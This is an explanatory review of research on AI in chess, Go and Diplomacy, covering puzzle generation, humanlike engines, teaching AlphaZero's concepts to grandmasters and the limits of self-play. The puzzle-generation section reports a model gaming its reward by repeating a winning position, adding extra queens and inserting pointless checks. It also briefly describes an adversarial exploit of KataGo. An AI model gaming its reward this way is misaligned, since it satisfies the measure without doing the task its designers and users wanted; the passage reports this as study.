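Brilliant moves also tend to be hard to appreciate. Both programs, especially Maia, underrated them in short searches. When Zaidi and Guerzhoy changed only Maia's estimate of the position after a move, setting it to a certain loss, the network's brilliance score rose by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect is small, and it describes the network's predictions, not people's reactions.

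The network would be less useful in ordinary games than its accuracy suggests, because brilliant moves are rare in them. In the test, it flagged 71% of brilliant moves and 15% of the others. If one move in 100 were brilliant, only about 5% of the moves it flagged would be brilliant, unless ordinary moves are easier to reject than the annotated ones in the test.

### Generating creative puzzles

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a model to compose positions that people would find surprising and beautiful. It first learned from Lichess puzzles, then generated positions of its own and received a reward for each:

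- 1 if the position had a single solution and the solution was counter-intuitive
- 0 if the position was legal but failed either test
- −2 if the position was illegal

A solution counts as unique if it gives a winning chance at least 25 percentage points higher than the second-best move does. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write the score for counter-intuitiveness as

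r = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9

where d is the depth at which Stockfish first finds the best move, up to 50, and v is the value of any piece that the move captures. The threshold is 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7 to find it, while a move that captures a queen, worth 9, needs a depth of at least 13.

Feng and colleagues used examples to build human taste into this reward. They chose 39 positions that fitted their idea of an appealing, counter-intuitive puzzle and 45 that did not, then looked for weights that ranked the first group above the second.

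Training on the reward raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% of Lichess puzzles. The model also earned the reward without composing good puzzles, by repeating a single successful position, adding extra queens, and letting the defender give pointless checks that made Stockfish take longer to find the solution. The researchers responded by rewarding only new positions, limiting the number of pieces, and penalising the model for drifting from what it had learned from real puzzles.

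Eight players with Lichess ratings of 2000 to 2400 then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, final choice by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Generated, chosen automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

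Feng and colleagues report that experts found their puzzles more creative and enjoyable than those from books, but this applies only to the few puzzles that experienced players picked from the 50 best-scoring positions for each theme. The automatically chosen puzzles scored above those from Lichess but below the book puzzles on creativity and fun. With so few puzzles and raters, a difference as small as 2.48 against 2.39 could easily be chance. The study also left out book puzzles that failed the reward's tests, and the raters might have liked some of them.

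For *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues asked three noted chess authors, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, to review the hand-picked collection. All three praised one puzzle, in which White offers both rooks and then retreats the queen to a corner to prepare the decisive attack, but otherwise they mostly chose different favourites. Levitt thought the endgame compositions were not yet good enough to win prizes, and the reviewers found some positions trivial or unrealistic. If experts disagree this much, a single reward can't capture all their tastes.

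Even the measurable qualities of a puzzle can conflict. Selkee and colleagues built a model that generates puzzles on a requested theme, such as a knight fork. Further training raised the share of positions with both a unique solution and the right theme from 22.4% to 42.3%. But among positions with a unique solution, the share that was counter-intuitive fell from 0.93% to 0.36%. Another version of the model raised that share to 2.23%, but it produced fewer positions with both a unique solution and the right theme than the model did before the extra training.

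### AlphaZero's sacrifices

DeepMind did not reward AlphaZero for beauty, but strong players admired its games. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, wrote in *Science* in 2018 that its dynamic style was much like his own. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, in their book about its games, *Game Changer*, praise how it gave up material for a lasting attack.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) describe engine play less favorably in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, writing that its style is often "alien" even to the best players and that commentators routinely point out "engine moves" that only a computer would play. Engine games can also seem dull because so many are drawn. AlphaZero drew most of its games against Stockfish, so its most admired games are not typical.

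People can find a move both alien and beautiful. Sadler liked the queen's retreat in the puzzle with the two rooks, and also called the solution's long-range moves very engine-like and hard for humans to spot.

Self-play could have encouraged AlphaZero's sacrifices. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from the results of games, so it could learn that an attack was worth more than the pieces given up for it. Stockfish 8 subtracted a set amount for lost material, which could be offset only by other parts of its evaluation or by gains found deeper in its search. But a network can also learn such values from another engine's games, as Stockfish's networks now do from Leela's data, so self-play isn't strictly necessary.

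Self-play alone doesn't determine how an engine plays. AlphaZero training runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up with different main replies to the Ruy Lopez. Complicated play is also not unique to self-play engines, since Stockfish sustained more strategic tension than people did, even when it searched only to shallow depths.

Hamade and colleagues also compared the moves that several engines chose. Versions of Leela that they retrained for another purpose still played much like the original, while a weakened Stockfish resembled none of the other engines. The particular network and search therefore seem to strongly affect which moves an engine chooses. A better test of style would have strong players rate games by engines of equal strength without knowing which engine played them.

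### What opponents thought of Allie

Enjoying a game against an engine is different from admiring its games as a spectator. Zhang and colleagues, who built Allie, invited people to answer a survey after each game in their Lichess experiment. Of those who answered, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The gap was larger for enjoyment, at 38.6% for Allie and 27.5% for Maia.

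If every reply came from a different person, it would take about 150 replies for each program to distinguish the gap in enjoyment from chance, and more than 900 for the gap in humanlikeness. The players also chose whether to answer, and they all knew that their opponent was a program. Maia was the only other program in the survey, so the results don't show whether people prefer humanlike opponents to ordinary engines. One player, rated 1139, did compare them, complaining that Lichess' weakened Stockfish plays bizarre moves and that a novice "would never give up their queen for no reason".

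Players also described habits that move-matching accuracy can miss. One player, rated 2004, found Allie least human when it readily traded pieces while a piece behind, since a person would keep more pieces on the board and hope for a mistake. Many players noticed that Allie blundered late in the game, although that is where it predicts human moves most accurately.

In tests on recorded games, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people had resigned and in only 0.1% of the others. One opponent wrote that it resigned exactly when a human would, but another had never got it to resign.

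### Is the strongest engine the best partner?

Hamade and colleagues tested how well strong engines work with a weak partner, the Maia network for players rated 1100. In their tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong engine or Maia makes it. In hand and brain, a variant that people also play, the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses a move with it. The standard strong partner was a version of Leela whose rating they estimate at about 3050.

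They designed three alternatives. One is Maia with Monte Carlo tree search, so it expects everyone to play like Maia. A look-ahead engine considers which moves Maia might make next and chooses the best option on average. The last is Leela with further training on games between mixed teams. Each played with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia, where a score above 50% means that it was the better partner:

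| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead engine | 66.5% | about 56% | 14.0% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | about 56% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
| Maia without search | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Leela was by far the strongest engine when playing alone, but all three alternatives were better partners. The best partner in hand and brain scored only half a point per hundred games against Leela in ordinary chess. But Maia without search did badly in both games, so being weaker does not in itself make an engine a better partner.

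In the tag-team games, the look-ahead engine's moves reduced its team's winning chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia partner lost 4.21. A slightly worse move by the strong engine was worthwhile if it left a position that Maia could handle.

Part of the benefit came from setting traps for the other team's Maia. Hamade and colleagues tested one version of the look-ahead engine that considered only how to help its partner, and another that only set traps. Helping alone was enough to beat Leela, with a score of 57.0%, but trapping alone scored higher, at 62.5%.

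The partners were all models, not people. When the researchers replaced the general Maia network with models of 23 individual players, the look-ahead engine's median score fell to 53.3%. It scored only 44% when its partner was a version of Stockfish weakened to Maia's level. A good partner has to suit the other player's habits as well as their strength. According to Hamade and colleagues, Hikaru Nakamura says that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often chooses a move that suits them over the best one.

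### Advice for a player who must continue alone

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a similar idea with people. They trained a network on 256 million Lichess positions to predict both the moves and the results of players at any rating. If a program may suggest only one move in a game, its best choice is the position s and move a with the largest

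Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

where V_H is the player's expected score without advice and Q_H is the expected score if the player makes move a and then continues alone. In the example at the start of this section, the program would suggest the quiet rook move, because its Q_H is 0.60. Stockfish would suggest the sacrifice, after which the player would score only 0.34. If the program may help again later, this rule is only an approximation, because Q_H assumes that no more help will come.

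In simulations, this advice was better than Stockfish's in a wide range of settings, particularly when advice was rare. Twenty people then played 600 games under different conditions. The advice significantly improved the results of weaker and intermediate players, and for strong players it did about as well as Stockfish's. The sample was small, especially when divided by playing strength.

Advice that helps a player in one game can still be bad chess. In the rook position, taking the pawn can score better than the sound move if opponents rarely notice the checkmate, and Narayanan and colleagues' rule would then recommend the blunder. Following that advice would help a beginner score points against other beginners but encourage a habit that stronger opponents punish.

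### Keeping search close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, looked for a compromise between playing well and playing like people. They choose the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / h(a))

where h is the policy of an imitation model and Q(a) is the expected result of move a. The first sum rewards good results. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero if π equals h and grows as π departs from it. The number λ sets the price of that departure.

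Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, makes Q(a) − λ × log(π(a) / h(a)) the same for every move. It follows that

π(a) is proportional to h(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose one move 70% of the time and another 30%, and the moves' expected results are 0.50 and 0.60 respectively. At λ = 0.1, the ratio of the second move's probability to the first's is 0.3/0.7 × e^(0.10/0.1), or 1.16, so the second move has a probability of 0.54.

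| λ | Probability of the better, less popular move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 |

The better move becomes the more likely choice once λ falls below about 0.12. Unlike a vote, this rule can promote a move that very few people play. If only 1% of people chose the better move, the rule would still give it a probability of 0.60 at λ = 0.02. But a move with zero probability under the human policy stays at zero.

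For chess, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which has a similar pull towards the policy that guides it. The constant c in the selection rule controls the pull, and a high value keeps the search closer to human play. They added 50 visits of search to three Maia networks and measured how often each matched the moves of players at its own rating:

| Network | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
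|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

A gentle search made all three networks match human moves slightly more often, and a freer one made them match less often. The gain was largest for the strongest players, which fits the idea that stronger players calculate more. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found that search made Maia's predictions worse, but they used an ordinary engine's settings.

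Jacob and colleagues found that, in chess and Go, adding search with certain settings made a network match human moves more often and win more than 85% of games against the same network without search. The opponent sampled its moves at a temperature of one, so it blundered often, and the result doesn't show how the program would do against people.

Allie's games on Lichess later provided that test, and adaptive search brought its strength much closer to its opponents'. More visits would normally weaken the pull towards human moves, so Zhang and colleagues kept the pull constant by increasing c with the square root of the number of visits. Carlson describes a related option in the Go engine KataGo, which can blend a network that imitates people into its superhuman search.

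Jacob and colleagues applied the exact rule to a version of Diplomacy without messages. In Diplomacy, seven players compete but also need to cooperate. At λ = 0.1, their program matched human moves about as often as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it outscored search with no pull towards human play by about 5%, so playing more like the other players can be an advantage in a game where success depends on cooperation.

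## Whether people can judge and learn from superhuman moves

Tying an engine's search to human play keeps its moves familiar. Engines without that constraint often choose moves that few people would consider, and people must then decide whether to trust, copy or learn from those moves.

Finding a good move unaided, recognising it as good when someone else shows it, and understanding why it is good are different abilities. In the rook position, a beginner who takes the pawn has failed to find h2–h3, but will recognise it as the better move once someone points out the checkmate. Understanding shows in other positions, where a player who has learned why a king needs an escape square will make a similar pawn move.

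The right move in the rook position is easy to recognize because the proof takes one half-move. Many superhuman moves have no short proof. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. The plan is slow and gives Black chances to respond, so nobody can confirm it by checking a few replies.

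### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and then to teach them to grandmasters. They represented each concept as a probe does, with a list of weights, v, for the internal numbers, z, in a layer of the network. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present.

They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because the stronger version had probably learned something there late in its training. AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred line of play for each position and several worse ones. The researchers then looked for the weights with the smallest total size that satisfy

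v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ₜ from a worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reverse the inequality.

For example, suppose a layer had only two internal numbers. They are (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the worse one. If v must separate the lines by at least 1 at each step, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0), so the concept depends only on the first number. (Without some such margin, v = 0 would satisfy the inequality.)

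This method produces many concepts that are familiar or apply to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected more positions in which the same weights separated good lines from worse ones. The network they taught was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

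They then checked for novelty. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the internal numbers varied in each set. A concept's novelty score is

error when rebuilding v from k human directions − error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero directions

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions described it better for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts would survive both stages.

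The novelty score shows that an idea is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents them. People might still know the idea but rarely use it. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, objects that players who miss a particular line in a puzzle may already know the idea and have only failed to calculate the line.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

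Four grandmasters took part, all of whom hold or have held a world title. The Lichess post names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous.

Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random and never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

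| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal article gives the last grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15. However, the article's reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, and so does the 44% in the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

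Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight gains and two losses gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin, and the 13 results came from only four people.

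The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. The grandmasters may have improved because they had warmed up or had learned to expect strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely in players who routinely look for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers ran this comparison on neural network students, and examples of the specific concept helped the networks more than random examples.

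The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero. A grandmaster who chose a different but equally good move got no credit. According to the preprint, grandmasters in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so some of them had learned to consider such moves without learning when to trust them.

One puzzle shows why such moves are hard to trust. The grandmaster brought a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, which seems to waste a move. But a few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king enough for White to stand better. If that pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

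The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", which suggests that they could recognise good moves they had not found. But the moves they praised came with AlphaZero's analysis. To test recognition alone, researchers would have to hide where each move came from and mix in some bad ones.

### What professionals learned in Go

Go offers much more data on whether people learn from engines. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The study used the Go engine KataGo to estimate each move's win-probability loss in percentage points, and scored the move's quality as 100 minus that loss. Quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, but rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in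 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the move at which each game departed from every earlier game in the database. These departures began to come earlier after 2016, although the growth of the database should have made them come later.

The quality of the new moves improved too. Before the programs arrived, a move that broke with all earlier games scored about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. Novel moves were then about as good as familiar ones on average, but not better.

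Professionals could have achieved this by memorising a program's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game is in a position nobody has seen before. Quality rose there too.
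- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's moves, where a memorised sequence would be useless. These also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before 2016. Human games still became more novel.

These results are hard to explain by memorisation alone, but they don't prove understanding, because a player might apply a program's general patterns of play to new positions without understanding them. KataGo also rates the moves here, and professionals study programs like it, so a player who learns to choose the moves it rates highly will score better even where its ratings are wrong.

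The before-and-after comparison has no control group, but Bilalić and colleagues describe a later study of Korean Go players that has one. Players who had no access to the new programs during their military service didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

Players' accounts suggest that they can learn from superhuman moves without fully understanding them. According to Scientific American, Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, said the games made him see Go "completely differently", and his world ranking then rose sharply. In Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a leading professional describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling" more than reasoning through each move. The article also quotes the view that top players "haven't yet been able to deduce the general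 principles behind AI moves".

### Why elite chess changed less

Elite chess shows no comparable jump. The gradual improvement that Bilalić and colleagues found among leading players did not visibly speed up when neural network engines arrived in the late 2010s. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier conference abstract by two of the same researchers (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), had analyzed 2.8 million moves and reported that these engines substantially helped adult elite players. That gain did not appear in the later, much larger analysis.

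Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and began to sacrifice material more often for long-term advantages. He went 125 games without a loss between July 2018 and October 2020. Yet by Bilalić and colleagues' measures, he played slightly less accurately in 2018 and 2019 than at his peak in 2012 and 2013.

One likely reason for the difference between the games is that chess players already had a superhuman teacher. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the best chess engines before AlphaZero were about 200 rating points above the best human player, while the best earlier Go program was nearly 2,000 points below. Within about two years, Go players went from having no useful computer teacher to having one far stronger than themselves. This explanation fits an earlier study cited by Bilalić and colleagues, which found that 1980s chess computers helped only players weaker than the computers.

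The two studies also cover different parts of the game. Shin and colleagues analysed the opening stages of Go, while Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each chess game. Grandmasters use engines heavily to prepare openings, and ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* lists openings among the areas that neural engines changed. Some of what chess players learned would therefore be missing from the data. The data from the last two years, 2020 and 2021, are also hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted tournaments.

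A player's accuracy can even fall when they use engines well. TechSpot describes how Hikaru Nakamura, at the 2024 Candidates tournament, chose a theoretically weaker branch of a popular opening because people had studied it much less. Such a move gets a slightly lower engine score, but the opponent has to work out an unfamiliar position in limited time.

### An engine trained on approval

Human judgment would matter much more if an engine learned from it directly. Suppose grandmasters look at a position and a proposed move, give the move a score, and an engine learns to play the moves that score highest. The result of the game plays no part. With invented numbers, four moves might compare as follows:

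| Move | Judges' first impression | Average result when judges play on | Strong engine's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showy but unsound sacrifice | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Natural developing move | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Slow regrouping of the pieces | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Apparent waste of time that prepares a queen sacrifice | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

An engine trained on first impressions plays the unsound sacrifice and avoids both of the best moves. More generally, it would learn to avoid retreats from an attack, moves that seem to lose time, pawn advances in front of its own king, and sacrifices with no quick return. AlphaZero's solutions to the grandmasters' puzzles include moves of all these kinds.

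Adding judges helps only with some of their errors. If judges see a move's true value V plus a shared bias b, training favours move x over move y whenever

Vₓ + bₓ > V_y + b_y

Averaging over many judges cancels out their individual errors but leaves their shared bias, b. The queen sacrifice is worth 0.20 more than the developing move, but the bias against it is 0.35 larger, so the engine never learns it. Shared mistakes limit a vote in the same way. Unlike a vote, however, an approval-trained engine can learn a move that no judge would have found, provided that the judges recognise it when they see it.

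If the judges play the position out, they see that the unsound sacrifice fails, and they score the slow regrouping well because a strong player can use its benefits. The move that prepares the queen sacrifice still scores badly, because the judges would have to find the difficult follow-up themselves. The scores now measure how well a move works for people. If the engine instead plays out the game for both sides, the judges only have to read the result, and the method becomes self-play.

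If the judges consult another engine and accept its evaluations, the model being trained is learning from that engine and probably won't surpass it. This was the case for DeepMind's transformer, which was trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Judges who overrule the engine may correct a mistake, but if it plays much better than they do, they will usually introduce one.

It also matters whether the judges evaluate moves or positions. A grandmaster who rejects a strange bishop move might still see that White stands well after the whole sequence. An engine that searches far ahead and uses human judgment only to evaluate the positions it reaches could therefore find moves that its judges would reject. Stockfish 8 worked in roughly this way, combining deep search with a handwritten evaluation. It was much stronger than the people who designed it, though they had tuned the evaluation partly from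 game results.

### Where people still see more than engines

A program can be far stronger than people overall and still have weaknesses they can exploit. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. He lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late. Self-play had rarely produced such positions, so KataGo had little training on them. KataGo's developers later trained it on similar positions, but researchers still found new ways to beat it.

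Pelrine learned the tactic from another program, which researchers had trained to search for KataGo's weaknesses. This is also a clear case of people learning from a machine's moves. They could study the program's games and copy its method because the tactic is simple to explain once someone has seen it.

Chess engines have blind spots too. Besides the endgame errors described earlier, they can misjudge fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. Suppose White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a bishop that moves on dark squares, and Black's lone king stands on a8. The pawn has to promote on a8, a light square, so the bishop can never drive the king away. The game is a draw, although White is about four pawns ahead.

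Engines handle this example easily with tablebases. Larger fortresses, with many pawns locked together, have too many pieces for tablebases, and an engine may show a winning advantage for dozens of moves while making no progress. A person can sometimes see at once that the attacker has no way in. This reasoning covers every continuation, however long, while a search has to stop at some depth.

Such insights could, in principle, let a person improve on an engine's play. In 2005 two American amateurs with several ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters using engines. Engines were much weaker then, and a person could improve their play a good deal by choosing which lines to examine and comparing the programs' answers.

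A person who overrules an engine today has to be very selective. Suppose a correct intervention gains 0.1 points and a wrong one loses 0.1. Someone who is right 30% of the time loses an average of 0.04 points per intervention. Someone who intervenes only in recognisable fortresses might still gain.

Results from correspondence chess don't show whether people can improve on an engine's play. Players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines, but nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been drawn. This would happen if people added nothing, but also if they added a little and the opposing engine could still hold the draw. A better test would include an engine playing without human help, with the same hardware and thinking time, and start the games from unbalanced openings so that small improvements could change the result.

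## When the chess result holds in other fields

AlphaZero surpassed human players without seeing a human game, and it could do so because chess meets four conditions:

- The rules are exact, so a program can work out where every move leads.
- Simulation is cheap, so the program can play millions of games and take back any move.
- Every game ends in a result that nobody disputes.
- The two players have opposed interests, so playing well against oneself is playing well.

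Few other activities meet all four, and each missing condition causes a different problem.

### What breaks without each condition

Without exact rules, a program trains in a simulation that may be wrong, and it learns to exploit any errors. Suppose a faulty simulator doesn't let Black's rook leave e8 in the rook position. Taking the pawn on a7 then wins material in every simulated game, and more training only reinforces the capture. When the program takes the pawn in its first real game, where the rook can move, it gets checkmated. A program can learn the rules from experience, as DeepMind's MuZero did, but it needs real games to do so.

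How much a system can practice depends on how fast its task can be simulated. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself. If each game were a medical treatment that took a year to show its effect, 44 million trials would take 44,000 years with a thousand patients at a time. If each were a ten-minute task for a robot, a thousand robots would need about ten months. Search is even harder to reproduce without a simulator, because it tries hundreds of continuations from the same position, while a surgeon can try only one. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, no simulator can substitute for most human activity.

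Without an undisputed result, a program can collect experience but can't tell which actions were good. *Echo* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents that work in digital workspaces. An agent can observe what happens after it makes a change, but nothing in the workspace indicates whether the change achieved what the user wanted. AlphaZero would have the same problem if it stored its training positions without z, the game result that its network learns to predict.

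The condition of opposed interests rests on a theorem. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy π* guarantees

u(π*, ρ) ≥ v for every opposing strategy ρ

where u is the player's expected result and v is a fixed number, the value of the game. If wins count 1, losses −1 and the game favours neither side, v is 0. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, suitable self-play methods converge to such a strategy. It doesn't lose on average to anyone, including people the program has never met.

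This guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. A program that practises with copies of itself will settle on one side and score 1 every time. If it has settled on the left and then meets people who keep right, it scores 0. More self-play can't correct this, because the program's score against itself is already perfect.

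The theorem's guarantee applies to π*, which real programs only approximate. That is why an amateur could beat KataGo. Self-play can also work without the guarantee, as it did in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a good test because, like chess, it has exact rules and an undisputed result and takes little compute to simulate. Only the players' interests are different. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. On each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs one unit to move and another to support it. The two units can belong to different players. In the version without messages, players can communicate only through their orders.

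If nobody wins, a common scoring system gives each player

score = C² / (sum of C² over all players)

where C is the player's number of centres. Four survivors with 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres would score 33%, 33%, 21% and 12%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without any human games. On each turn, DORA considers a set of promising actions for every player and looks for an approximate equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Training then moves DORA's policy towards that equilibrium and its value estimate towards the equilibrium's expected result. A turn often allows more than 10²⁰ actions, and the only good one may have a one-in-a-million chance of being picked at random, so DORA also makes small changes to actions that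 already look good and keeps the improvements.

The researchers first tested DORA on France against Austria, a popular two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules as the full game, but in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Against top human players, DORA scored 87% in 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But a program they trained specifically to exploit DORA scored 90.5% against it.

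The seven-player game went differently. Here the opponents were other programs. SearchBot had learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" program began with networks trained on human games, then improved its value estimates by self-play while still taking its candidate actions from the human policy. In each test, one program played against six copies of another:

| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
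|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse against six copies of DORA than DORA did against six copies of SearchBot, so DORA isn't simply weak. Nearly every program did badly against other programs, even ones trained by the same method from a different random start.

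Conventions explain this pattern. Suppose two allies attack a province, so one must move and the other must support that exact move. Either unit can be the one that moves, but the attack fails if both move or both support. One group of players might always let the northern unit move, and another group the southern one. A newcomer who guesses has a 50% chance of matching an ally once, but only about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row.

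Chess players have conventions too, such as their favourite openings, but a player doesn't need the opponent to share them. Separate AlphaZero runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, but they would still be able to play each other well. A sound line of play does at least as well against any other reply as it does against the best one, whereas a plan that depends on an ally can be ruined if the ally departs from it.

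### Keeping self-play close to human play

DORA met human players in the seven-player game in 2022, when Bakhtin and colleagues held a tournament to test a new program, Diplodocus. In each of 200 games, one program played six people, who knew that a program was taking part but not which player it was. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. Each program played 50 games, and the ranking covers the 43 people and programs with at least five:

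| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, strong pull towards human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker pull | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat a model that imitates people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

So the method that had beaten top players in the two-player game produced a roughly average player here. Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA, a gap too large to be due to chance. The tournament was too small to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players.

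Diplodocus uses the rule described earlier, which rewards good results and penalizes departures from an imitation model, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. It treats the other players as a mixture of types, from those with a high λ, who follow human habits closely, to those with a low λ, who mostly pursue results. Diplodocus chooses most of its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that value, adding 0.001 to a move's expected score makes the move e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the alternatives. The imitation model therefore barely constrains Diplodocus's own choices, and human data matters mainly because it helps the program predict what the other players will do.

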